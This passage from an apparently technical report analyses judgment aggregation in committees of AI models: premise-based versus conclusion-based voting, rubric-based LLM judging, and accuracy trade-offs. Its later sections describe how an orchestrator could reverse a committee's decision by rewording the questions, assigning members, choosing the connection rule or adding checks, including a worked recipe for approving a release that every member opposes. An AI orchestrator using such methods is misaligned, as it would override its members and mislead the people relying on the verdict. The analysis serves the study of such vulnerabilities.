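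An agenda is *nested* if its propositions can be ordered so that each implies the next. Dietrich's example is a series of forecasts that prices will rise by at most 1 per cent, at most 2 per cent, and so on. Each member's answers then amount to one cut-off, and majority voting returns the median member's cut-off. Few agendas are nested. An agenda with two issues, such as {p, q}, is also safe under the third result, but only if the orchestrator can't choose a larger agenda that contains p, q and r.

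### Voting on whole worlds

The second result in the table may not end the search, because the full guarantee, which protects the release decision, also covers changes unrelated to equivalent premise sets, such as the bank chair's introduction of growth. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, required only that the result stay the same when someone redescribes the problem without changing it. Their example comes from the German parliament's 1991 debate about moving from Bonn to Berlin. A committee could vote on whether the parliament should move and whether the government should move, or on whether the parliament should move and whether parliament and government should be in the same city.

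In the release problem, each premise set gives every world a code made of two answers:

| World | {p, q} | {p, r} | {q, r} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure and correct | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | Yes, yes |
| Only secure | Yes, no | Yes, no | No, no |
| Only correct | No, yes | No, no | Yes, no |
| Neither | No, no | No, yes | No, yes |

A *translation* reassigns the codes. A rule is *translation invariant* if translating every member's answers and then applying the rule gives the same result as applying the rule first and then translating its output. There are 24 ways to assign four codes to four worlds, and also 24 ways to choose one of the three premise sets, order its two questions, and word each question positively or negatively. So for this problem, translation invariance protects only against the choice of premise set and the order and wording of its questions.

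Majority voting on each premise fails the test because it counts the two parts of the code separately. The rules that Cariani and colleagues call *sectarian* pass it. A sectarian rule sorts the members into groups that agree on everything, chooses one group based only on how the members are divided, and adopts that group's world. Translation never splits or merges these groups, so every sectarian rule is translation invariant.

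If there are at least two more worlds than members, sectarian rules are also the only translation invariant ones. Suppose a translation invariant rule adopts a world that no member holds. There is at least one other world that no member holds. A translation that swaps these two worlds leaves every member's answers unchanged, so the outcome must stay the same. But invariance also requires the outcome to switch to the other world, which is a contradiction. The rule must therefore always adopt some member's world.

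The three-member release committee has four worlds, one fewer than this bound requires. It could therefore use a stranger invariant rule: whenever exactly one world has no supporter, adopt that world. Cariani and colleagues use rules of this kind to show that the bound can't be lower. If one member thought the program secure but not correct, another thought it correct but not secure, and the third thought it neither, this rule would ship a release that all three oppose. Three independent premises give eight worlds, enough to exclude such rules for committees of up to six.

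The most natural sectarian rule is a plurality vote on whole worlds. The committee adopts the world held by more members than any other and breaks ties in favour of the lowest-numbered member. Cariani and colleagues regard their theorem as a possibility result because this rule is reasonable and not dictatorial.

This doesn't contradict Dietrich's theorem of 2006, because plurality voting violates independence on states of the world. If two of five members vote for a world, it wins when the other three vote for three different worlds and loses when they all vote for the same one, even though its supporters haven't changed. Dietrich proved that his condition is sufficient to prevent reversals between equivalent agendas, not that it is necessary. In the terms of his 2016 article, the stronger form of coherence already makes a committee treat equivalent agendas alike. Also requiring independence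 for everything the agenda settles leads to a dictator.

In the release example, however, the plurality vote ties because the three members hold three different worlds. The tie-break favours member 1, so the release ships, but if member 2 came first, the committee would hold it back. In a three-member committee, ties occur in exactly the 24 profiles where equivalent premise sets lead to different worlds. Under plurality voting, whoever numbers the members decides those cases, instead of whoever chooses the premises.

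Cariani and colleagues acknowledge that, above their bound, no translation invariant rule with complete answers can treat all members alike. When every member holds a different world, the rule must pick one member, and it picks the same one even if the members exchange views.

Any such rule is also either dictatorial or open to insincere voting. In the release example, member 3 opposes the release because it has found a security hole. If it falsely reports that the program is secure but produces wrong output, its report matches member 2's. Their shared world then wins 2 to 1, and the committee holds the release back.

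Plurality voting also ignores partial agreement. Suppose the release policy had three conditions and the committee five members. Two members think the program fails all three conditions. The other three judge it secure but differ on the other two conditions, so no two of them hold the same world. The world with the most votes is then the one in which the program is insecure, although a majority finds it secure. With ten independent premises there are 1,024 worlds, and if all were equally likely, three members would hold three different worlds 99.7 per cent of the time.

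A rule could account for partial agreement by measuring how far apart two worlds are, but that distance can depend on the choice of premises. "Secure and correct" and "neither" differ in two answers under {p, q} and in only one under {p, r}. Cariani and colleagues prove that the only translation invariant measure of distance treats any two different worlds as equally far apart.

They prefer to drop the requirement that the committee answer every question. The committee could then return all the worlds tied for first place, which restores equal treatment of the members. In the release example, it would return all three members' worlds and conclude only that the program is secure or correct. This leaves the release undecided, though under a policy of never shipping without a positive decision, the program would not ship.

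Under plurality voting, the orchestrator can also change the result by adding an unrelated question. Suppose member 1 rates the program secure and correct, while members 2 and 3 rate it secure but not correct. The plurality vote goes against the release. If the orchestrator adds a question about the documentation on which members 2 and 3 disagree, the vote becomes a three-way tie, and member 1's world wins the tie-break. The new agenda isn't a translation of the old one, because it settles more.

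*Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation* (Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic, 2016) proposes a condition that would prevent this move. Whenever an agenda divides into logically independent parts, a rule should give the same result whether it handles the whole agenda at once or handles each part separately and combines the answers. Several known rules satisfy the condition, including the *median rule*, which selects the world that matches the largest number of individual answers.

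However, separability doesn't protect against a switch of premises. Like p and q, p and r are logically independent. The median rule therefore takes a majority vote on each premise in both {p, q} and {p, r}, and the release decision reverses as before. If the orchestrator puts p, q and r on the agenda together, each of the members' three worlds matches five of the nine individual answers, so the median rule also produces a tie.

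Asking for numbers instead of yes-or-no answers doesn't remove the problem. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example in which three experts estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the two. The median estimates of the first two variables are 106,000 euros per worker and 26 million workers, which imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median of the direct GDP estimates is 2,900 billion. Averaging also gives conflicting results, 3,090 billion from the first two variables and about 3,016 billion from the direct estimates. Whoever chooses which variables to ask about can therefore choose between these figures.

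### Respecting a unanimous conclusion

A committee that keeps premise-based voting might settle for a smaller safeguard, never overruling its members when they are unanimous about the conclusion. Dietrich and Mongin studied rules that decide each premise by the votes on that premise alone and also accept every proposition, premise or conclusion, that all members accept. For committees of three or more whose answers must be consistent and complete, they proved that every such rule makes one member a dictator over the premises if and only if three conditions hold. (Premises here include their negations.)

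1. Some contradictory set with no superfluous members contains at least three premises.
2. Some set of this kind becomes consistent if one negates an even number of the premises in it.
3. A chain of implications leads from every premise to every other, with further propositions on the agenda available as assumptions.

If the premises also settle every other question on the agenda, the dictator decides those questions too. If the committee may leave some questions open, the theorem allows an *oligarchy*, a fixed group whose members must all accept a premise before the committee does.

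The release committee avoids this result because p and q fail conditions 1 and 3. In the damages case with three premises, the first two conditions hold but the third doesn't, because denying one premise never helps to establish another. Nehring's raised thresholds work for this reason, but they treat "the defendant had a duty" and "the defendant had no duty" differently. Dietrich and Mongin show that the first two conditions are enough to produce a dictator if the rule must use the same method for every premise and its negation. All three conditions hold for a policy of shipping a release when it meets at least two of four requirements.

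Whether this safeguard is available therefore depends partly on how finely the orchestrator divides a question. This is why merging negligence and causation protected the damages panel.

### How often reversals occur and who can find them

These impossibility theorems require a rule to work for every possible profile, so a single bad profile disqualifies a rule even if no real committee ever produces it. The theorems therefore prove that reversals are possible, but they don't show how common they are.

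The theorems also don't describe what an agenda setter would do. Dietrich analyses opportunities for manipulation without modelling the setter's preferences, although he thinks that under many plausible preferences setters would take those opportunities. Slavkovik points out that judgment aggregation normally takes the agenda as given. To study attacks that combine several issues into one, theorists would also have to model the agenda-setting stage.

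How much an orchestrator can gain by choosing the premises depends on what it knows about the members' views at that stage. Suppose again that each of three members is equally likely to hold any of the four worlds. The committee then ships the release in 16 of the 64 profiles, or 25 per cent, under each of the three equivalent premise sets. An orchestrator that knows nothing about the members' views when it chooses the questions therefore gains nothing by preferring one set to another.

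If it knows the whole profile, it can ship the release in 28 cases, or 43.8 per cent. These are the 18 switchable profiles and the 10 in which at least two members think the program is both secure and correct. If it wants to block the release, it can limit shipping to the last 10, or 15.6 per cent.

An orchestrator may need only partial knowledge to choose the outcome when the worlds are not equally likely. In the large committee whose members each accept a premise with probability 0.6, an orchestrator that knows only this tendency can choose the outcome before any member answers, by putting either the two premises or the conclusion to the vote.

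## Whether some premises are the right ones

An orchestrator that switches premises to change the answer abuses its position only if there was better reason to use the premises it dropped than the ones it chose. The literature offers four possible reasons to prefer particular premises: an outside authority prescribes them, the members base their view of the conclusion on them, they are logically independent, or the members answer them more accurately than other questions. We can test each reason on the release example by comparing {p, q} (the program is secure, its output is correct) with {p, r}, where r again means that p and q have the same truth value.

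### An authority that prescribes the premises

A court in a contract dispute votes on validity and breach because contract law makes these the elements of the claim. For the release committee, company policy plays the same role. The policy requires security and correctness and contains nothing about whether the two go together, so by this standard {p, q} are the right premises.

The case for p and q as the premises rests on the policy's wording, because its logic fits p and r equally well. A policy of shipping any program that is secure and is either good on both counts or bad on both would allow exactly the same releases, but its two conditions would be p and r. To choose the premises, an authority must therefore determine not only which releases are allowed but also which findings the committee has to make, as legal doctrine does for a court.

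An authority can also pose too many questions. In the debate about Bonn and Berlin, the German parliament considered separate motions on moving the parliament, moving the government and keeping the two in the same city. The answers to any two determine the third, and Cariani and colleagues see no reason to prefer one pair to another.

For some problems, no authority specifies which variables should be the premises. Dietrich and List consider premise-based voting plausible when it is clear which variables are basic and which derive from them, but they warn that there may be no clear criterion for a complex system such as the economy or the climate. In their GDP example, they derive GDP from productivity and the number of workers, but they also define productivity as GDP per worker, so a panel could just as well start from GDP and the number of workers. Dividing the median GDP estimate by the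 median estimate of the number of workers gives about 111,500 euros per worker, while the median of the direct productivity estimates is 106,000.

The authority also has to be independent of the orchestrator, which rules out a rubric that the orchestrator has written for the occasion.

### The members' reasons

Pettit's case for premise-based voting starts from the expectation that individuals should be able to give reasons for their actions, and that those reasons should fit together. List calls the first demand *conversability* and the second *integrity*. Pettit extends both to groups and calls this "the collectivization of reason". If the release committee votes only on c, it holds the release back but can't tell the developers what to fix, because a majority finds the program secure and a majority finds its output correct.

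This standard also favours {p, q}. No committee member counts it as a merit that a program is either both secure and correct or neither, since an insecure program with wrong output would also qualify. Member 2 opposes the release because the output is wrong, and it could explain that to the developers without mentioning r.

The standard gives a clear answer here because all three members reason from p and q, but members of a committee may reason from different premises. In the Bonn and Berlin debate, one person might consider the parliament and the government separately and conclude that each belongs in Berlin. Another might care most that ministers work near the parliament, and decide where the government should go on that basis. Voting on each institution follows the first person's reasoning, and voting on the parliament and on whether the two should share a city follows the second's. Whichever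 pair of premises the chair picks, the group reaches its conclusion by reasoning that only some members share.

A group can avoid the problem by following what List describes as a "minimal liberal" view, on which its members should agree on what to do and leave their reasons private. A legislature may be unanimous about protecting a natural habitat although some members value its wildlife, others its religious significance and others the income from tourism. An official declaration that the habitat is protected out of respect for God's creation would offend an atheist environmentalist who was happy to vote for protecting it. Members can also deliberate until they share enough of their reasoning for the majority judgments to be consistent, but List cautions that this will not always work.

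List does not think that a group should always give priority to its premises, or always to its conclusion. He compares the retrial case, in which each judge finds a different flaw, with two other cases with the same pattern of votes.

- In the habitat case he would keep the reasons off the agenda, so the legislature creates the park.
- In the retrial case he would give priority to the conclusion, because refusing a retrial wrongly is the error that harms the defendant. The court orders the retrial.
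- In a criminal case, each judge thinks the defendant committed a different one of three crimes, so all three want a prison sentence. Here List would vote on the premises, because a court must name the crime and because this lowers the risk of punishing an innocent person. The defendant does not go to prison.

So the same judgments lead to different decisions, for reasons that someone could state before the vote. For the release, this approach would favour a direct vote on c if the company feared flawed releases more than delays.

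### Logical independence

If the premises are logically independent, the majority's answers to them are consistent. But {p, q} and {p, r} are both independent, since all four combinations of answers are possible in each, so independence gives no reason to choose one set over the other.

A stronger condition can favor some premises over others. Cariani and colleagues report that Nehring calls premises *epistemically independent* when the reasons that bear on one have no bearing on the others. Suppose a member believes that the output is correct and then finds a security hole. It must change its answers on p and r, so those two are not epistemically independent, but it has no reason to change its answer on q. The premises p and q pass this test to the extent that security and correctness are separate matters. In real software they may not be, because a single bug can both corrupt the output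 and let an attacker in.

### Accuracy

The fourth standard applies when the premises are matters of fact. In the eighteenth century Nicolas de Condorcet showed that if each member is right about a yes-or-no question more than half the time, and the members' errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. List concludes that a group seeking the truth should vote on the questions for which its members meet these conditions.

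Suppose each member has a 0.7 probability of being right about p and the same probability of being right about q, and its errors on the two are unrelated. A member is right about r if it is right about both or wrong about both, because two mistakes cancel out. The probability of this is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A majority of three is right about p with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, but about r with probability 0.619. A committee would need roughly two dozen members to judge r as reliably as three members judge p.

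In the case of the release, suppose the four worlds are equally likely and the committee votes on p and q.

- If the program is secure and correct, both majorities must be right, which has probability 0.784² = 0.615.
- If only one premise is true, the committee wrongly ships when it is right about the true premise and wrong about the false one. This has probability 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.169, so the decision is right with probability 0.831.
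- If both premises are false, both majorities must be wrong for the program to ship. The decision is right with probability 0.953.

The second case covers two of the four worlds, and the average over all four is 0.807. In a direct vote, each member accepts c with probability 0.49 if the program is good on both counts, 0.21 if it fails on one and 0.09 if it fails on both. A majority of three then accepts c with probability 0.485, 0.114 and 0.023 respectively, and the average probability of a right decision is 0.809.

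| What three members vote on | Ships a good version | Ships a flawed version | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 61.5% | 12.8% | 80.7% |
| p and r | 54.1% | 15.3% | 77.0% |
| c alone | 48.5% | 8.3% | 80.9% |

Voting on p and r does worse than voting on p and q in every column, so by accuracy {p, q} is the better choice of premises. Accuracy doesn't settle whether the committee should vote on p and q or directly on c, because each method does better on one kind of error. If half of all versions were good, instead of a quarter, voting on p and q would be right 74.3 per cent of the time and voting directly on c 70.1 per cent.

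The near tie comes from the profile in the original example. Voting on p and q gives a different result from voting on c only when one member believes "both", one "only secure" and one "only correct", which happens in 6.6 per cent of cases. When members vote 2 to 1 for p, the no cancels one yes, and the remaining yes makes p 70 per cent likely. The same goes for q, so the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Each premise is therefore likely to be true, but the conclusion is slightly more likely to be false than true. Voting on p and r also blocks the release, but by finding the program secure and its output wrong, which is only 21 per cent likely.

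In a very large committee the tie disappears. Voting on p and q almost always leads to the right decision. So does voting on p and r, because 0.58 is still above one half, but the committee has to be much larger. A direct vote on c is right only 75 per cent of the time, because just 49 per cent of the members accept c when it is true, so the committee holds back every good version. This result depends heavily on the members' exact accuracy. If they were right about each premise 72 per cent of the time, about 52 per cent would accept c when it was true, and a large committee that voted on c would also almost always be right.

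Members may also judge a conclusion better than its premises. In List's example, a space agency's board of experts must decide whether a shuttle is safe, which it is only if every component works. If one component is faulty, each expert may be more likely than not to sense a problem but unlikely to blame the right part. Suppose 60 per cent of a large board thinks something is wrong, but no more than 30 per cent suspects any single component. The board would ground the shuttle if it voted directly on safety, but would declare it safe if it voted on each component, because a majority would think each one works.

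Even a question like r can be the easier one to answer. Suppose that each of two thermometers is either accurate or reads two degrees too high. A member can put them side by side and see whether they give the same reading, without knowing the temperature. If members make this comparison correctly 95 per cent of the time but are right about the first thermometer only 70 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, their resulting judgement of the second thermometer will be right 68 per cent of the time. By the standard of accuracy, they should then vote on the comparison and one thermometer rather than on each thermometer.

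These calculations assume that the members' accuracy is known and that it doesn't change from case to case. Dietrich and List replace the second assumption with a weaker one, that members tend to be competent, meaning that an accuracy some distance above one half is at least as likely as one the same distance below it. Larger groups then still do better than smaller ones, but their reliability typically stays below a limit that is short of 100%. If a faulty test suite makes every member more likely to be wrong than right about q in one release out of ten, a very large committee will be wrong about q in about a tenth of its decisions.

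### When members vote strategically

One theorem seems to conflict with the small advantage of the direct vote in a committee of three. In *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, de Clippel and Eliaz (2013) prove that voting on the premises can always do at least as well as voting on the conclusion when all members want the correct decision and each has imperfect evidence about the premises. This holds for any committee size, connection rule, pattern of errors and majority threshold short of unanimity.

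The apparent conflict comes from different assumptions about how members vote. List's comparison and the figures above assume that members report what they believe. In the model of de Clippel and Eliaz, members may answer in whatever way best serves the common aim, and the theorem compares *equilibria*, patterns of voting in which no member could improve the decision by changing its own votes. They show that for every equilibrium of voting on the conclusion in which all members follow the same strategy, there is an equilibrium of voting on the premises that leads to the same decisions. In the release example, members accept both premises if they would vote for c and reject both if they would vote against it, whatever they think of each premise. Each premise then gets as many votes as c would, and the committee's accuracy rises from 0.807 to 0.809.

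List describes the same behaviour in members who disagree and care only about getting the conclusion they want. If they all vote this way, the two procedures always reach the same decision.

Voting on the premises can also be strictly better than voting directly on the decision. In an example from de Clippel and Eliaz, three members must decide yes exactly when at least two of three premises are true. If the first and third are true, each member sees both with probability one half and otherwise sees only one. In every other case, the members see the truth. A member who sees one true premise can't tell whether it has missed another, so in a direct vote it can only guess. In a vote on the premises, a member who sees only the first and a member who sees only the third each supply the premise the other missed. With the example's probabilities, honest votes on the premises lead to the wrong decision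 12.5 per cent of the time, compared with 17.2 per cent for the best strategy in a direct vote.

In large groups this advantage almost always becomes negligible, because strategic members can also make a direct vote reliable. Suppose members of a large release committee always vote for c if they have found no flaw, and vote for it one time in five if they have found one. About 59 per cent then vote for c when the program is good on both counts, and at most 37 per cent do when it isn't, so the committee is almost always right. It can make sense for a member who has found a flaw to vote for c, because a single vote matters only when the others are evenly split. If honest members of a large committee split evenly, the program is probably good, since at most about a fifth of them would accept a flawed one.

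If members shared an aim and voted strategically, the choice between {p, q} and {p, r} would also make no difference. With either set, the program ships if and only if both questions pass, so members who knew this could answer the question about r as if the orchestrator had asked about q. The orchestrator can reverse the decision by switching sets only if members answer each question as asked.

### Intuitions about the procedure

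The psychologist Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, tested how stable people's preferences are about which procedure suits a case. In his first experiment, 260 adults read that seven experts had assessed an employee. Four experts thought the employee competent and four thought him motivated, but only two thought he was both. Participants read one argument for counting the votes on each quality and another for counting the experts who accepted both. They rated each argument and then decided whether the employee was "competent and motivated". After two unrelated tasks, they answered the same questionnaire with "incompetent" and "unmotivated" replacing the original words.

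In the positive version, 61 per cent made the decision that follows from voting on each quality, compared with 45 per cent in the negative version, which had the same numbers in the table. A second experiment, with 244 other participants, used "or" instead of "and". Three experts accepted each quality and five accepted at least one. When the wording was positive, 57 per cent made the decision that follows from a direct vote, compared with 44 per cent when it was negative.

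In all four conditions, most participants chose the verdict that was more favorable to the employee. The direct vote produced that verdict in two conditions, and the vote on each quality produced it in the other two. An earlier experiment that Bonnefon describes fits this pattern. Its participants clearly preferred a direct vote when that vote spared someone a job that nobody wanted, but their preference was much weaker when the vote denied someone a job that many people wanted.

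The shifts are moderate, and the positive version always came first. Bonnefon thinks it unlikely that the order explains the result, but he can't exclude it. The participants weren't necessarily confused, since someone might reasonably want stronger evidence before calling an employee incompetent than before praising him. They also chose between two ways of counting votes and never compared equivalent premise sets. But if people's sense of the right procedure depends on the verdict it produces, that sense is a poor guide for anyone who has already seen the answers. This applies to reviewing an orchestrator's choice as much as to making it.

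### Whether any description is privileged

Cariani and colleagues doubt that every decision problem has a right set of premises. They take their argument from a dispute in the philosophy of science about what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another. One proposal was to count each theory's errors about elementary facts. In 1974 the philosopher David Miller objected that the count depends on which facts one treats as elementary. If the program is secure and correct, for example, the theory "only correct" has fewer errors than "neither" when p and q are treated as elementary, but more when p and r are.

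Some philosophers replied to Miller that nature makes certain properties basic, so every theory should start from those. Cariani and colleagues allow that this may be a viable position in metaphysics, but they see no reason why every decision problem should have a primary formulation. If no one has the authority to choose the premises, the members would have to debate the choice, and Cariani and colleagues find it unclear what the debate would be about or why it should end in agreement. They therefore favour translation invariant rules, under which the choice of premises makes no difference to the conclusion.

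According to the arguments from reasons and from accuracy, the right premises depend on how the members reach their answers, which can differ even between logically equivalent premise sets. If each member looked for security holes and compared the output with known results, it investigated p and q and worked out r from them. It can cite its findings on p and q as reasons, and it is more likely to be right about them than about r. One could check this by asking the members how they reached their answers, or by testing them on cases where the truth is known.

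This reply works for the release, where authority, reasons and accuracy all favour {p, q} over {p, r}. It is weaker in the Bonn and Berlin case. There may be no fact about where a government ought to sit, so accuracy may not apply, and the members may reason from different premises. The standards can also conflict, as in the thermometer case, where accuracy favours the comparison but a laboratory that must explain why it rejected an instrument needs a finding on that instrument. None of the four standards decides whether the release committee should vote on p and q or directly on c. Pettit's argument supports voting on the premises, while List's concern about the worse error may support a direct vote. For three honest members who are right 70 per cent of the time, the two methods differ in accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point.

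## How an orchestrator comes to choose the premises

The reasons for preferring one premise set to another matter only if whoever writes the questions acts on them. On a committee of AI models, the program that divides up the task usually writes the questions, and it may write new ones every time.

### From a task to a set of questions

*FLOWSTEER* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes *planner-executor* systems, in which one model plans the work and others carry it out. The planner breaks the user's task into subtasks, assigns each to an executor with a particular role, and decides which executors see which others' results. A final step combines the results into one response. In this report's terms, the planner is the orchestrator and the executors are the committee members.

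A release decision would go through such a system in four steps:

1. The task comes in. If the user asks whether the new version may ship and includes the company's policy, the user has already fixed the conclusion and what it requires. If the user only asks whether the version is ready, the orchestrator has to decide what "ready" means.
2. The orchestrator writes the subquestions. This fixes the premise set. It can ask whether the program is secure (p) and its output correct (q), or replace q with r, that p and q have the same truth value.
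3. The orchestrator assigns the members. This determines whose answers count for each premise.
4. The orchestrator combines the answers. This fixes the connection rule in practice. A short program might ship the release if both premises pass. But if a model writes the final response from the members' reports, there may be no written rule at all.

Li and colleagues describe a planner that builds a new workflow for each task, so it has no fixed list of questions to follow. They also show that text from outside the system can influence how a planner divides a task, so the questions may serve someone else's aims.

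If each subtask goes to a single executor, there is no vote, but the choice of questions can still reverse the answer. Suppose the orchestrator sends its first question to member 2, who thinks the program is secure but not correct, and its second to member 3, who thinks it is correct but not secure. If the questions are p and q, both members answer yes and the release ships, although neither would ship it. If the questions are p and r, member 2 accepts p and member 3 rejects r, so the orchestrator concludes that the program is incorrect and holds the release.

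The orchestrator could also keep p and q but swap the two members. Member 3 would then reject p and member 2 would reject q, so the release would fail on both premises. An orchestrator that gives each question to one member can therefore change the conclusion by choosing who answers which question, as well as by choosing the questions.

### A panel that grades with a rubric

Models also serve on committees that grade other models' work. They often use a rubric, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. With a *holistic* rubric, judges give one overall judgment; with an *analytic* rubric, they score each of several dimensions; and with an *atomic* rubric, they answer yes-or-no questions, called *checks*. Voting on an overall verdict is the conclusion-based procedure,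 and voting on each check is the premise-based one.

A working example comes from Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, who test how well AI systems answer questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. The part of the benchmark that requires professional expertise has 120 questions and works as follows:

1. Experts write a question about one or more files, together with a reference answer.
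2. Experts write a list of *assertions*, single claims that a good response should contain. A question about a company acquisition has 49 of them, one of which is that revenue in the base year was $1,500 million.
3. Three models (GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) each decide whether a system's response contains each assertion. They see the question and the response but not the files.
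4. An assertion counts as met if at least two of the three judges accept it. The system's score is the share of all assertions that it meets.

The experts choose the premise set in step 2, and the benchmark's designers choose the connection rule in step 4; the judges choose neither. A separate reviewer checks the experts' work, so no single person or program acts as the orchestrator.

How the experts divide a claim can affect the score. One draft assertion said that people associate injecting carbon dioxide underground less with carbon removal because the gas may not stay there as long and because the purpose is usually to recover more oil and gas. The reviewers split it into two assertions, one for each reason, so that each had a clear yes-or-no answer. Suppose one judge finds both reasons in a response, another finds only the first and the third finds only the second. The original assertion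 fails 2 to 1, but each of the new ones passes 2 to 1, so the response scores zero out of one with the original assertion and two out of two with the new ones. The release example has the same voting pattern.

Averaging limits the damage from any one such case, because each of the 5,414 assertions in this part of the benchmark moves the score by less than 0.02 percentage points. But it also gives more weight to topics with more assertions. Shaik and colleagues checked whether the weights mattered, first by counting every question equally and then by using weights that experts had assigned to the assertions. The three systems they tested kept the same ranking both times. Both checks reweighted the existing assertions but did not divide them differently. If a user accepted only responses that met every assertion, the way a single assertion was split could decide whether a response passed.

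### What the orchestrator has to know

An orchestrator that already has the members' answers can calculate which questions will give the result it wants. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, point out that when a judge answers each check separately, the stored answers are enough to work out the verdict of any rubric made from those checks. Ten checks make 1,023 possible rubrics, including the full one. They use this to measure what each check contributes, but an orchestrator could use it to pick a rubric by its verdict. The calculation assumes that a judge answers a check the same way whatever other checks are on the list. In their tests, 2.1 to 3.5 per cent of answers changed when the list became longer or shorter, about as many as when they ran the same rubric twice.

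A smaller rubric usually settles less than the full one, so choosing it changes the problem. But a consistent member's answers to one premise set also determine its answers to any equivalent set. With k independent premises there are 2ᵏ worlds, and (2ᵏ)! ways to give each world a different sequence of k yes-or-no answers. Reordering the questions or wording them negatively doesn't create a new premise set, so we divide by the k! orders and the 2ᵏ choices of wording. This leaves three premise sets for two premises, 840 for three and about 54 billion for four.

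A committee voting on three premises can adopt a world that no member holds, which is impossible with two. Suppose a release must be secure, correct and documented. Member 1 thinks the program is only secure, member 2 only correct, and member 3 only documented. All three members oppose the release, and each condition would fail 2 to 1.

The orchestrator can still get the release approved by asking, for each pair of conditions, whether the program meets either all three conditions or at least one of the pair but not the third.

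| | Secure, correct | Secure, documented | Correct, documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 (only secure) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 2 (only correct) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Member 3 (only documented) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 |

Each of the eight worlds has a different combination of answers to these questions, so the questions settle exactly the same propositions as the original three conditions. Only a program that meets every condition gets three yeses. The committee therefore ships the release, although every member thinks it fails two of the three conditions.

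The same method works whenever three members hold three different worlds and there are at least three independent premises. The orchestrator gives the world it wants a code of all yeses, and gives each member's world that differs from it a code with a single no, each in a different place. Every question then passes, and the committee adopts the chosen world, whichever it is. It is hard to imagine an innocent reason for asking such questions. The method works only if the members can answer them correctly.

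An orchestrator that hasn't seen any answers can still use the bias described earlier. Under an "and" rule, it can split the conclusion into premises to make approval more likely, or put the whole conclusion to a vote to make refusal more likely. Under an "or" rule, the effects are reversed.

For a grading panel, this bias can be large. In an example from Asgari and colleagues, an output must pass all ten checks in a rubric, and each check wrongly fails 5 per cent of correct outputs. If the errors are independent, a single judge passes 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, of correct outputs. If three such judges also make their errors independently of one another, a panel that votes on each check passes 93 per cent of correct outputs, while a panel that votes on the judges' overall verdicts passes only 65 per cent. Both figures fall to 60 per cent if the judges always make the same mistakes.

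An orchestrator may also know something about the members without seeing their answers. Shaik and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among their judges involved Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they suggest that it applied stricter criteria than the other two. An orchestrator that assigns each question to one model could use this knowledge to choose whether a stricter or more lenient judge gets the decisive question.

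### When the questions change the conclusion

Asgari and colleagues measured how much the choice of checks can change a verdict when the judge and the outputs stay the same. They built 12 artificial cloud-computing environments, each with known security problems, and wrote reports that an automated security agent might produce. Their first set had 24 correct reports and 48 with a single flaw, such as a missed problem or an invented one. The judges were three of Anthropic's Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Each judge worked alone, and a report had to pass every check.

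| What Sonnet used to judge the reports | Correct reports passed |
|---|---|
| No checks, only its overall verdict | 100% |
| 6 checks written by hand | 95.8% |
| 4 checks generated by Opus | 20.8% |
| 8 checks generated by Opus | 2.1% |
| 12 checks generated by Opus | 4.2% |

Changing the judge made little difference. The three judges passed 95.8 to 100 per cent of correct reports with the handwritten checks, and 0 to 4.2 per cent with the twelve generated ones. With no checks, Sonnet passed every correct report, but it also passed every report that had missed a problem, so its standard was very lenient. With the six handwritten checks, it rejected every flawed report.

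Nearly every generated check that failed a correct report required something outside the task. In one environment, anyone on the internet could read a company's payroll files, and nobody had turned on the logging that would show who had read them. A correct report had to identify both problems. But the generated checks also required it to recommend closing public access and to mention that the storage accounts lacked resource locks, which prevent accidental deletion.

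The generated checks changed what "correct" meant, from a report that identifies the problems to one that also explains how to fix them, so this isn't a reversal in the sense defined earlier. Changing the meaning of a conclusion gives an orchestrator more power than choosing among equivalent premise sets, and it doesn't require the members to disagree. If all three release members think the program is secure and correct but has no documentation, no choice of equivalent premises can block the release. But an orchestrator that also requires documentation can block it under any voting method that respects unanimous answers.

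The voting paradox is also ruled out as an explanation, because a single judge, if consistent, reaches the same conclusion from every equivalent premise set. A panel of these judges would probably have reached much the same verdicts, since all three models agreed on 97 to 98 per cent of individual checks when Asgari and colleagues had them grade six versions of the rubrics.

The effect also appears in data with human labels. RAGTruth is a collection of answers and news summaries in which human annotators marked every claim that the source didn't support. Sonnet passed 80.6 per cent of the faithful responses when it gave only an overall verdict, 77.5 per cent with three generated checks, 55.6 with six and 41.2 with ten. The share of unfaithful responses it caught rose only from 88.1 to 95.0 per cent. In SummEdits, whose summaries human annotators labelled as consistent or inconsistent with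 their sources, ten checks lowered the pass rate of consistent summaries from 91.1 to 76.7 per cent. The generated checks for SummEdits rarely required anything that a consistent summary lacked.

### The same checks, combined differently

Two other comparisons come closer to the pure case because they keep the checks and change only how the judge's answers lead to a verdict.

For the first, Asgari and colleagues used a larger set with 36 correct reports and a different list of generated checks, averaging fewer than eight per environment. Two of the 36 correct reports (5.6 per cent) passed when a report had to pass every check, and 25 (69.4 per cent) passed when it could fail one. The judge's answers were the same both times, so the connection rule caused the whole difference. Three rounds of rewording the checks had left the pass rate at 5.6 per cent.

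This shows how much power step 4 gives an orchestrator, even after someone else has fixed the questions. It doesn't show that tolerating one failure is the better rule. In the payroll environment, the handwritten checks caught five flawed reports, but four of them failed only one check and would have passed under that rule. Nehring's result also applies to this rule when a panel has four or more checks, so no vote threshold can stop such a panel from overruling unanimous judges.

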